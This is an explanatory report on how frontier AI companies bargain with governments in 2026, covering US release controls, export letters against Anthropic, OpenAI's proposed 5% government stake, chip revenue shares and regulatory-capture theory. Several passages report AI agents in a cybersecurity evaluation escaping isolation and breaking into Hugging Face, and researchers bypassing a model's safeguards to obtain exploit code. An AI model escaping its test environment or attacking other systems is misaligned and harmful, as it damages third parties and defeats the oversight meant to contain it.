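# Regulatory and policy capture by frontier AI companies, and the use of political deals in place of legitimacy

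## Frontier AI companies and what governments can do to them

A frontier AI company develops the most capable general-purpose AI models. Examples include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress in August 2026, the policy analyst Adam Conner defines a frontier model as one that matches or exceeds the most advanced models of the day. A company that led last year can therefore drop out of the group if its models don't keep up. Conner considers OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind clearly ahead of the other developers, which include Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek.

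Governments regulate these companies and buy from them, and the US government is also discussing part-ownership. The fear is that a company will give officials something of value in return for gentle treatment, and that regulation will gradually come to serve the industry over the public. Some of what the companies offer might also benefit the public, which makes it hard to tell which deals are improper. For instance, Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* reported that OpenAI discussed giving the US government a 5% shareholding while the White House was still deciding how widely the company could release its newest models.

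### What the companies need from governments

A frontier AI company depends on officials at several points in its business. It earns money from a model only after releasing it, and in 2026 the US government began to decide when companies could release models. It sells abroad and employs foreign engineers, so export rules can affect both its customers and its staff. Its data centres need building permits and grid connections, which public authorities can delay, and Conner notes that distrust of AI is increasingly expressed as anger at data centres. A company that wants to list its shares on an American stock exchange must also file a prospectus for the Securities and Exchange Commission to review, and an open quarrel with the government can worry investors.

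Government contracts bring AI companies money but also expose them to pressure. According to Conner, the Department of Defense has fought since February 2026 to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", after the company tried to negotiate the terms for providing AI for classified systems. OpenAI signed its own contract for classified systems the day after the government moved against Anthropic.

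Public opinion of AI was getting worse. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, described most of the country as deeply sceptical, with midterm elections coming. People feared for their jobs. They could also point to incidents such as one in July, when supposedly isolated OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the evaluator METR, found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic might soon be worth trillions of dollars, and that President Trump and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders both thought the government should get a share of the windfall.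 A company that offers to share its wealth can hope to both answer the public's complaint and please officials.

### The American controls of 2026

The Trump administration entered office promising to keep government out of the AI industry's way. Instead, it has intervened in individual companies without clear rules, a practice that Axios' *AI+ Government* calls a "shadow AI policy". This policy began with Mythos, a model Anthropic announced in April that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

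On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Under section 3, agencies develop a classified set of tests for how well a model can attack computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency, the US signals-intelligence agency, decides whether a model meets the threshold for a "covered frontier model". The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom the company and government choose together. Participation is voluntary, and under section 3(c) the scheme does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

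The order doesn't define a trusted partner. It also doesn't limit how long the partners may keep a model to themselves, so press accounts of a 30-day review before *public* release probably misread it, as Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* pointed out. CSIS took the order as a sign that the administration had little interest in regulating the industry. That was a fair reading of the text alone, but it no longer held after ten days.

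On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was for a small number of partners working on cyber defence. Three days later Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from accessing either model inside or outside the United States. The company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

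The letter was an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes how far the letter stretched existing practice. Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights (the numbers that training produces) or source code, as a controlled technology. The letter also treated remote use of a model over the internet as an export, although the department's advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 pointed the other way and Congress was still considering a bill to grant that power. Finally, the letter used a rule about military intelligence in particular countries, such as China and Russia, to justify requiring a licence for every foreign person. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have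 the directive struck down.

It is disputed whether the order responded to a real danger. The government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities, in one case with code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic maintained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in playing the finding down, and Mayer Brown thought that what was publicly known of the models' abilities gave the government's worry about foreign military intelligence a factual basis. The government's reasoning is harder to follow. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order rested on an evaluation of the risks, and that the department's Center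 for AI Standards and Innovation was responsible for assessing models, S&P Global (2026) reported. Anthropic says that researchers at the same centre tested both its old and its new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Both accounts may be true, but nobody has published the assessment that would reconcile them. Kessler also confirmed that the letter had not gone through interagency review, and said that none was required.

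The controls ended through negotiation. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and customers regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which it said blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It had also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious bypasses, staff to work on shared government priorities, a "significant compute allocation" for government testing and research, and work towards a common industry standard. Commerce dropped the requirement after Anthropic agreed to these commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the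 model’s return*. Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

The classifier directly addresses the stated complaint. The staff and computing power go beyond what that complaint called for, but they have an obvious safety use, and Anthropic presents them partly as a continuation of nearly two years of joint testing, so they are not necessarily political concessions. No public document shows which commitments the government required and which Anthropic volunteered, so outsiders cannot tell whether a given commitment was a remedy for the complaint or a concession to the government.

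While Anthropic's models were still offline, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners that the government had approved. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI complied and opened GPT-5.6 to around 20 companies on 26 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, OpenAI wrote that such a process should not become the long-term default. The administration cleared a broad launch in early July.

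### Licensing without a licence

*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an October analysis for the legal publication Lawfare, called the result a "de facto AI model licensing system". Conner had given the reasons in the August article. A licensing authority sets the standard that a product must meet and decides who may have it early and when it may go on general sale. The administration was now doing all of this for frontier models without explicit authority from Congress. In Conner's view, no single step created a licensing regime, but the steps together amounted to one. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, made a similar criticism, describing the June order as an involuntary preapproval regime in all but name.

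The label "licensing" seems right for the events of June and July, even though OpenAI agreed to the request and the government has used export controls this way only against Anthropic, perhaps as a one-off emergency measure. When a congressman asked what would compel the next company to come forward, Kessler testified that developers now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" and can restrict the spread of a model whose maker strays from the order's pathway. A company that hears this from the head of export control, two weeks after a competitor got its product back, is only formally free to refuse. Whether the label fits from August onwards is harder to judge because the rules are secret.

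The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework. It had classified the benchmarks and thresholds, and it also withheld the framework itself, which was not classified. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued on 1 September to obtain the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority for the scheme, none of which the administration had disclosed (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The government produced 132 pages. The AI commentator Gary Marcus, who saw them, judged that they revealed the framework only "very partly" (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, which reproduces the first page). By early November the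 National Cyber Director's office had declined to hand over key documents despite a September agreement, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In Lawfare, Conner lists basic questions that remain open: which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether a participating company may still share its models with foreign governments.

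### The European powers

The European Union set out its powers over AI companies in a published statute, the AI Act. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models*, August 2026). Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and hear its reply, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine.

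Officials in Brussels also have discretion, because they choose whom to investigate and how far below the ceiling to set a penalty. They may soon use it. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month, after both companies disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems.

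### Why discretion can be bargained over

Officials have discretion when they may decide a case either way and there is no published standard by which they, or anyone checking their work, can judge which decision is right. Suppose a new model would earn $100 million a week and an official can hold it back for four weeks. Immediate approval would be worth $400 million to the company, or more if a rival is about to launch, and the official would lose nothing by granting it. The company would therefore come out ahead if it won that approval with any favour costing less than $400 million. The favour could be a bribe, but it could also be a contract on softer terms, a public show of support, or shares. If the law instead sets a public test, a deadline for the result and a right of appeal, a model that passes goes on sale whatever the company has given, so the official has no delay to waive in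 return for a favour.

Well-connected companies may therefore be content with an arrangement that looks like a threat to them. An article in Just Security argues that large firms confident of their access gain more from shaping executive discretion than from comprehensive regulation, and can use a small circle of trusted partners to keep competitors out. Some of the facts fit this argument. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that three of the largest developers saw the draft framework, while open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. The law firm A&O Shearman was soon advising companies to approach agencies early and position themselves for trusted-partner status.

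Other facts fit this account badly. Anthropic lost its two best models for almost three weeks and responded by asking for a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the GPT-5.6 restriction "bad news" when he announced it. Official discretion benefits a company while it is in favour but becomes dangerous if it falls out of favour. No company can be sure where it will stand next year, which gives each of them a reason to keep officials happy.

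There is also a reasonable case for discretion. Model capabilities change faster than legislatures write rules, and a published cyber threshold might help a developer train its model to score just under it. Conner, a severe critic, concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar. But outsiders cannot check whether such an action is legitimate. Under secret rules, Conner writes, a president could hold back one company's model and release that of a competitor in which his family had invested. This is a hypothetical, and Conner has no evidence that it has happened. But the separation between the testers and the politicians may be shrinking. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), staff at the Commerce Department's testing centre, since renamed, recently received a request to report informally to a White House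 office.

A fixed rule still leaves room for bargaining. Companies can press legislators for a rule that suits them, and a regulator can neglect to enforce it. But companies have to win over more people this way, and the process leaves more of a record than a private letter followed by private talks.

### Shares and public funds

Several of the proposed bargains involve ownership. A share is a unit of ownership in a company, and it entitles its holder to a proportionate part of any profits the company pays out and of the price if the company is sold. When a company issues new shares, existing owners' portions shrink, which is called dilution. If a company with 95 shares creates five more and gives them to the government, the government owns 5%, and someone who held 19 of the original shares drops from 20% to 19%. Holders of voting stock can vote on directors and major decisions, while holders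 of non-voting stock have only the financial claim. A public wealth fund is a state-created fund that holds investments for citizens and may pay them dividends. Even small holdings could be worth a lot, since 2% of a $3 trillion company is $60 billion.

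## What AI companies have offered governments

In 2021, years before the US government had any say over OpenAI's releases, Sam Altman proposed paying the public in company shares. In his essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, he suggested a tax on all companies above a certain valuation. Each would give a national fund shares worth 2.5% of its market value every year, as Gardels recalls in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. If the fund never sold any shares, it would own about 22% of each company after ten years. Altman later took a smaller, voluntary proposal to the White House, and the officials who heard it soon gained power over OpenAI's products.

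### From a private pitch to a 5% stake

Altman first suggested government shareholdings to Trump in early 2025, according to NOTUS's *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants*, which broke the story in June 2026. Two of its three anonymous sources said Altman had discussed the idea with senior officials from time to time since then. In early 2025 the administration was still promising to leave AI companies alone, so the first pitch can't have been a response to the release controls of 2026, but it may have been an attempt to befriend a new president.

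OpenAI published a version of the idea in a policy paper on 6 April 2026, which Bloomberg Government covered that day in *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026). The paper called for a "Public Wealth Fund" that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, including people with no investments. In the passage Gardels quotes, the fund would buy long-term assets in AI companies and in other firms that use AI, and could pay its returns directly to citizens. The paper left companies and policymakers to decide together who would fund it. It also said that regulation should not "entrench incumbents through regulatory capture". OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), the web page that accompanied the paper, called the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory" and invited comments. OpenAI received more than 400.

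Government ownership of stakes in AI companies became a public political issue in June. On 2 June Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to take 50% of the largest AI companies' stock for a public fund. Three days later Trump told reporters that the government might take stakes of its own. "It would be a beautiful thing," he said, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*. That morning David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, had warned that nationalising AI would speed up a "corporate-government fusion". People in the industry had stakes of only 1% to 5% in mind, according to Axios' *Trump* (2026). Trump expected the companies to agree to give something back to the public and thought this would "make it very popular", Fortune (2026) reported.

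The Financial Times reported the 5% figure on 2 July, citing two people familiar with the talks. Investors had valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March, which made the stake worth about $42.6 billion, according to Egypt Independent's *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake* (2026), a CNN reprint. Altman and other executives had suggested that each leading American AI company put 5% of its equity into a vehicle like the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests that state's oil wealth. Ya Libnan's *OpenAI proposes handing 5% stake to the Trump administration* (2026), a CNBC reprint, said Anthropic, Google and Meta would be expected to match the offer. None of the three had indicated that it would, according to Tom's Hardware. Altman had apparently raised the idea with Trump, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Lutnick's department had lifted its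 export controls on Anthropic's models two days before the story appeared.

The reports left several terms unspecified, including whether the shares would carry votes and who would decide when to sell them. Axios mentioned that they could be placed in Trump accounts, the new federal investment accounts for children. Putting the shares in children's accounts and putting them under the president's control would both be ways of giving the government 5%, but only the second would give officials a stake to manage and trade on.

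No agreement had been reported by early December 2026, and news coverage of the talks stopped after July. That month, a person familiar with the talks called them "very preliminary", according to Axios, and The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly offers the Trump administration a five percent stake* described them as "conceptual". A completed secret deal seems unlikely, because OpenAI was preparing to list its shares and would have to disclose a transfer of that size to investors. People close to the talks also thought that any deal might need an act of Congress. The government had acquired its Intel shares with money from an existing law, the CHIPS Act, and no similar law covers AI developers. In July, Congress was also about to leave for its summer recess and then the midterm campaign.

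### Anthropic's plan for capital accounts

Trump's remarks in June caught Anthropic off guard, according to a Financial Times report cited by Fortune (2026). An unnamed person quoted in Your AI Reference (2026), a news digest that would be weak evidence on its own, said the company was not in talks with the administration about a stake. NOTUS reported discussions with "major" AI companies, in the plural, so companies other than OpenAI may have been involved even if Anthropic was not.

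Anthropic (2026) published its own wealth-sharing plan in June, as part of an economic policy framework that sorts proposals by how badly AI hurts employment. At about 5% unemployment, the company proposes that the government give every American an investment account early, so that the money has time to grow. The government already opens such accounts for children. Anthropic would make them permanent and extend them first to young adults entering work and people in the jobs most exposed to AI, then to all working-age adults. Holders could use the money for retraining or moving house. Policymakers would also add ways to fund the accounts, "including with equity in AI companies".

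That last phrase could mean that companies would donate the shares, or that the government would collect them through a tax or buy them with public money. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's web summary, mentions widening the accounts' "permitted holdings", which would fit any of the three. If the government bought the shares, Anthropic and its competitors would gain millions of new shareholders without giving anything up.

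The framework lists stronger possible measures for a future in which unemployment passes its historical peaks: higher capital gains taxes, levies on AI use and sovereign wealth funds. The company says it is not yet ready to advocate any of them. In an essay published around the same time, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was a little more definite, suggesting that a universal basic income could be funded by taxing "relevant companies" or raising the capital gains tax, Fortune reported.

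OpenAI's April paper and Anthropic's framework are both public, and neither specifies any sums. At least on paper, neither includes a request for anything from an official in return. The July proposal differed because it included a number and Altman was discussing it privately with the government that was restricting his company's latest model.

### Why OpenAI might give shares away

OpenAI's case for a public stake is that if machines do more of the work, a larger part of national income goes to the machines' owners, and most people own very little. The richest tenth of Americans hold 93% of all shares, according to Gardels. Wages can't make up for that if AI pushes them down. A public stake would pay people as owners, and Altman argues that this is the best way to share the gains. He also wrote in the Financial Times that same week that "citizens and their elected representatives must make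 the rules" for the technology, as Axios reported.

This is a serious argument for public ownership of AI shares, and Altman's 2021 essay is decent evidence that he believes it. But the argument doesn't explain why one company and the executive branch should settle the amount and terms in private. The tax he proposed in 2021 would have served the same purpose and drawn less suspicion. In his defence, a company can only offer what it owns, and Congress had not passed such a tax.

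Several investors told Axios that the idea looked like a PR stunt. One, who held shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic, called it more of a "political move" to win the administration's favour than something that would benefit the public. These investors know the companies well, but they also had reason to criticise a plan that would shrink their own holdings. Reporters at the Financial Times took a similar view. In their opening sentence, which Weiß (2026) quotes in *FT*, they described OpenAI as seeking to "clear political obstacles by securing financial buy-in". That is their interpretation, and OpenAI declined to comment to them.

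OpenAI's suggestion that its rivals make the same gift fits better with an attempt to win goodwill for the whole industry than with an attempt to buy favour for itself. A company that hoped for better treatment than Anthropic would not normally suggest that Anthropic make an identical gift. OpenAI would also lose nothing if the others refused, since officials would remember who had offered.

Sebastian Mallaby, an economics writer at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks OpenAI's offer of a stake to the government was really aimed at the stock market. In the podcast *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, Patterson points to the company's easy access to capital as evidence that its finances are strong. Mallaby replies that OpenAI is losing money and had secured only about a third of the $122 billion it said it had raised in its last funding round. He argues that new investors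 would take a government shareholding as a sign that Washington wanted the company to survive and would steer contracts towards it. He cites the precedent of Intel, where Lutnick reportedly phoned technology executives after the government bought in and asked them to consider Intel for their chips.

The market explanation accounts for the revival of the stake idea in 2026 better than for its origin. OpenAI expected to lose $14 billion that year, according to internal projections that Lichtenberg cites. Senator Elizabeth Warren had already pressed Altman in January about a possible taxpayer rescue, after the company's finance chief spoke of a government "backstop" (Office of Sen. Elizabeth Warren's *Warren Presses OpenAI CEO on Spending Commitments and Bailout Requests* (2026)). OpenAI also filed confidentially for a share listing in the same month that the talks became public. But Altman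 first spoke publicly of a listing in the autumn of 2025, as Fortune (2026) notes, and by then he had been pitching the stake for months.

Donating five per cent of OpenAI before its listing would cost the owners $75 billion if the listing values the company at $1.5 trillion. Fortune adds that a donation before the listing "costs relatively little", but it is hard to see why, since the owners give up the same share of the company whenever they donate it.

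The stake may also work as insurance against regulation. Owners give up a small, certain part of their company to make a large loss less likely. That loss might be a long ban on new models, or a levy much larger than 5%, like the one Sanders wants. Lichtenberg reports that Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, had been warning fellow executives that people who wanted to nationalise AI developers had momentum. If voters receive dividends from AI companies, some of them will oppose rules that cut the dividends, and politicians will notice that opposition, so the insurance doesn't depend on a corrupt official.

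### A worked example of the bargain

The insurance idea can be put into numbers. These are illustrative, and OpenAI has published no estimate of its own. Suppose the owners of an AI company see a 50% chance that the government will impose a restriction costing 20% of the company's value. If they do nothing, they can expect to keep 1 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.90 of what they have. If they give away 5%, they own 0.95 of a company that faces the restriction with some new probability p. The gift pays for itself when

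0.95 × (1 − 0.2p) > 0.90

which holds when p is below about 0.26. The owners come out ahead only if the gift cuts the risk roughly in half, from 50% to 26%. At OpenAI's March valuation, they would be spending $42.6 billion to reduce an expected loss of $85.2 billion.

The gift would be pointless against a smaller threat. If a restriction had a 50% chance of costing the company 10% of its value, the expected loss would be 5%, so the owners would gain nothing by giving away 5%, even if the gift removed the danger completely. It would therefore be foolish to spend 5% of OpenAI, or $42.6 billion, on releasing one model sooner. At $100 million for each week of delay, the figure used earlier to value an approval, that sum would cover more than eight years of waiting. The trade makes sense only against a threat to the whole business. For instance, a 15% chance of losing half the company is an expected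 loss of 7.5%, and 5% might be a fair price for removing that risk.

The example assumes that owners care only about average returns, that they can estimate the odds, and that the restriction takes effect either in full or not at all. It also assumes that a government given 5% for easing one threat won't make another the following year. Owners who expected another threat would offer less or nothing. Votes attached to the shares would also make the deal worse for owners, since officials could use them against management.

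The sum isn't enough to establish a motive either. Someone who gave the shares purely out of concern for the public would face the same inequality, and might be pleased that it favoured the owners. The owners can also gain for reasons unrelated to regulation. If the government's presence raised the listing price by more than about 5.3%, the remaining 95% would be worth more than the original whole, which is all that Mallaby's explanation requires. Altman, who made the offer, may not be doing this calculation for his own benefit, since he told the Senate in 2023 that he held no equity in OpenAI.

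### The chipmakers' revenue share

Nobody has shown what OpenAI would get in return for the 5% stake. In August 2025, by contrast, the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the US government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in exchange for the export licences they needed to make those sales. The chips were Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308, less powerful models that the companies had designed to satisfy earlier export rules. The administration had blocked the H20 in April. Trump told reporters that he had asked for 20% and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had talked him down to 15%.

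By that account, the government asked for the payment and the company negotiated over the amount, so it was not strictly an offer. The payment is also hard to reconcile with the purpose of export controls. A 15% fee doesn't make a sale to China any safer if the chip would help the Chinese military, and the law gives the government no reason to hold up a harmless sale. Officials argued that the sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on second-rate American hardware. That may be right, but it is a reason to grant the licence without charging for it. Lawyers pointed out that the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and that the 2018 export-control statute forbids fees for licence applications.

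The arrangement seems to have brought the US government very little money. In late August 2025, Nvidia told investors that the government had not yet published a regulation to implement it. The Chinese authorities then discouraged their companies from buying the H20, and Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth in the next full quarter. The US government's 15% share of that would have been about $7.5 million.

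The practice grew anyway. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25%. In January 2026 he imposed a 25% tariff on a narrow group of advanced chips, which would apply to H200s passing through the country on their way to China. Competitors and courts can at least examine a published tariff, but officials still decided who could export.

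### Investment pledges

Most of what AI companies have promised governments is spending by the companies themselves. On 21 January 2025, the day after his inauguration, Trump announced Stargate alongside Altman and the heads of Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank. The companies planned to spend $500 billion on American data centres over four years, starting with $100 billion immediately. Altman told Trump that they could not have done it without him. Trump promised to use emergency declarations to help them get enough electricity.

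A pledge like this gives the treasury no money. The companies own whatever they build, and OpenAI needed the computing power whoever was president. Builders had been at work on the first site, in Abilene, Texas, since 2024. The president gets the announcement and a claim to the jobs. The company gives up little beyond the credit for a decision it has mostly made already, and in return it can hope for quicker permits and grid connections. Communities near a data centre may benefit from the investment or resent it, but they have no part in the exchange.

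A company can choose the size of a pledge for how it will look. At a White House dinner in September 2025, Trump asked Mark Zuckerberg how much Meta would invest in the United States. Zuckerberg said at least $600 billion through 2028. A live microphone then caught him apologising to Trump and saying he hadn't been sure "what number you wanted to go with". Meta later stood by the figure, and it may well spend that much. But a number picked with the president's wishes in mind is poor evidence that a company will invest more than it would have anyway. Anthropic announced a $50 billion data-centre plan that November and linked it to the administration's AI policy, though without a White House ceremony.

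Pledges are also hard to enforce. No official can sue a company for building less than it promised at a press conference. But an official annoyed by the shortfall can slow down a permit, so a pledge may leave the company more exposed to official discretion in later years.

### AI services for a dollar or less

In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the federal government, began announcing agreements to supply AI systems at nominal prices. OpenAI offered its business version of ChatGPT to each federal executive agency for $1 for a year. Anthropic matched the price within a week and extended the offer to Congress and the courts. Google then asked for 47 cents per agency. In September xAI charged 42 cents for 18 months of access to its Grok models.

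The discount is substantial but small compared with a shareholding. If 100,000 officials used a service that normally costs $30 a month, the company would forgo $36 million a year, less than a thousandth of the value of the 5% stake. (Both inputs are invented to show the scale.) Of all the offers, these discounts look most like ordinary business. Software companies often give new customers a cheap first year in the hope that they will find it hard to leave, so no political motive is needed to explain the prices. The GSA published the terms, several competitors took part, and taxpayers got a bargain.

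These offers still matter politically. An agency whose staff rely daily on one company's product has something to lose if a regulator restricts that product. Officials used to paying $1 will eventually face the full price, and the company will then be negotiating with people who can also delay the release of its models.

In February 2026, about six months after Anthropic's $1 offer, Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products because of its dispute with the Department of Defense. If the cheap services were meant to win protection, they won little. Any competitor can match such a discount, so it gives officials little reason to feel obliged to the company.

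### Agreements with other governments

Outside the United States, the companies have mostly offered partnership. Anthropic signed a memorandum of understanding with the British government in February 2025, and OpenAI signed one that July. Neither is legally binding. OpenAI's covers possible uses of its models in public services such as justice and education, possible investment in data centres, and more sharing of technical information with the AI Security Institute, the British body that tests advanced models. Britain was still deciding whether AI companies could train on copyrighted books and music without permission, and whether to pass an AI law. The memorandum contains no commitments to OpenAI on either question, but it puts the company in regular contact with a department that would help decide both.

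Some of these offers are closer to sales. The Guardian reported in August 2025 that Altman and Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, had discussed giving everyone in the country the paid version of ChatGPT. The idea would have cost the government up to £2 billion, but it did not go ahead.

The United Arab Emirates went further than Britain. In May 2025 OpenAI and several partners announced Stargate UAE, a cluster of data centres in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of one gigawatt, roughly the output of a nuclear reactor. The Emirates agreed to invest in Stargate's American sites in return. The project depended on American chips that needed export licences, so OpenAI had to satisfy both governments, and the promised Emirati investment helped it with the American one. Stargate UAE was the first partnership under OpenAI for Countries, a programme the company had launched earlier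 in May to help other states build data centres and to adapt its products for their citizens.

Companies can also make such agreements with regulators. OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to oppose its conversion to a more conventional company in October 2025, so it accepted conditions on safety oversight and its nonprofit's control, and promised to stay in California. The conditions clearly relate to the attorneys general's duty to protect charitable assets, but the promise to stay looks more like a benefit to the state's economy.

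### Whether the pressure eased afterwards

Around 26 June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. The 5% offer became public on 2 July, and within days the administration cleared a broad release. The timing could suggest a trade, but it isn't enough to show there was one.

However, Altman had been proposing a government stake for more than a year when officials asked for the restriction, so the proposal had not prevented it. Anthropic, which was reportedly not in the share talks, got its models back on 30 June, slightly before OpenAI did. This shows that release did not require shares, though Anthropic had by then made other commitments to the government, including computing power and staff. OpenAI had also made concessions besides the proposed stake. Fortune's *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S. officials* (2026) reports that Altman spoke of "many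 changes" made during those talks. If those were changes to the model or its safeguards, they could explain the clearance by themselves.

Pressure from outside the White House continued. The House Oversight Committee had been investigating possible conflicts of interest in Altman's investments since May (House Oversight Committee (2026)). In August, Representative Greg Casar and colleagues demanded the logs of the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face (Office of Rep. Casar (2026)). When OpenAI replied without providing them, Casar called the answer "insufficient" (Office of Rep. Casar (2026)). As a Democrat in a Republican House, Casar could embarrass the company with his letters but could not force it to release the logs.

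Florida sued OpenAI in June, before the 5% offer became public. Eight more attorneys general sued on 14 October, alleging that the company had presented ChatGPT as safe, particularly for children, when it was not, Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users. California sued on 16 November over the Hugging Face break-in, which it called a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times's *California sues OpenAI* (2026). The state had accepted OpenAI's conditions and its promise to stay in the state 13 months earlier.

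These lawsuits are good evidence that OpenAI had not bought general protection, but weak evidence about the federal government, which would have received the shares. A state attorney general would receive no part of a federal stake and answers to different voters. A fair test would compare how federal officials treated OpenAI after July with how they treated similar companies that had offered nothing, but outsiders cannot make that comparison because of the release framework's secrecy.

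Even a clear fall in federal pressure would not prove an exchange. Public anger about AI could have produced both the restrictions and the offer to share wealth, with no trade between them. Officials might also relax because a model passed its tests. Continued pressure would not rule out an exchange either, since a government still waiting for its 5% has a reason to keep the pressure on until it gets the shares. An investigator would need evidence linking the pressure to the stake, such as a message in which an official ties a release date to the stake, or a witness who heard the terms. There is such evidence for the chipmakers' deal, because the president described it to reporters himself.

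## Regulatory capture: definition and proof

Trump's own account of the chipmakers' deal is good evidence of a single exchange, but regulatory capture is a lasting pattern. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) defines it as a process in which an industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's interest. The definition covers how officials apply rules as well as what the rules say, so an industry can capture an agency without changing its written rules.

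Many people use "capture" more loosely. The legal scholar Cary Coglianese writes in The Regulatory Review's *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture* that the left sees capture in weak laws and lax enforcement, while the right sees it in strict laws that burden small firms and newcomers. Both may be right about particular cases, but each needs to show that the industry caused the result and that the result harmed the public. Most of the theory explains why capture would happen and helps much less in proving that it did.

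### How the theory developed

In 1892 Richard Olney, a railway lawyer who soon became US attorney general, wrote to a railway president about the Interstate Commerce Commission, one of the country's earliest national regulators. He advised against seeking the repeal of the law that created it. Olney thought the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision while supervising almost nothing, and he expected it to take "the business and railroad view of things" as it aged. As Carpenter and Moss point out, the letter proves only that one interested lawyer predicted capture, though writers have often quoted it as proof that the railways did capture the commission.

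The political scientist Marver Bernstein turned the prediction into a general theory in *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955), which describes a life cycle of agencies. Public anger at an industry builds until the legislature creates an agency. The young agency is keen but inexperienced, and the industry's lawyers outmatch it. By the time it matures, the public and the legislature have lost interest, so its staff hear mostly from the companies they regulate. In old age it mainly protects the industry's existing arrangements.

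Bernstein's cycle depends on the public losing interest, and Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) explains why it would. Suppose a rule costs 200 million people $25 a year each and gives 100 companies $25 million a year each. Few people will spend a day fighting over $25, especially when a win would also benefit everyone who stayed home, but each company can profitably spend millions defending the rule. So the rule survives, even though the public loses $5 billion a year and the companies gain only $2.5 billion.

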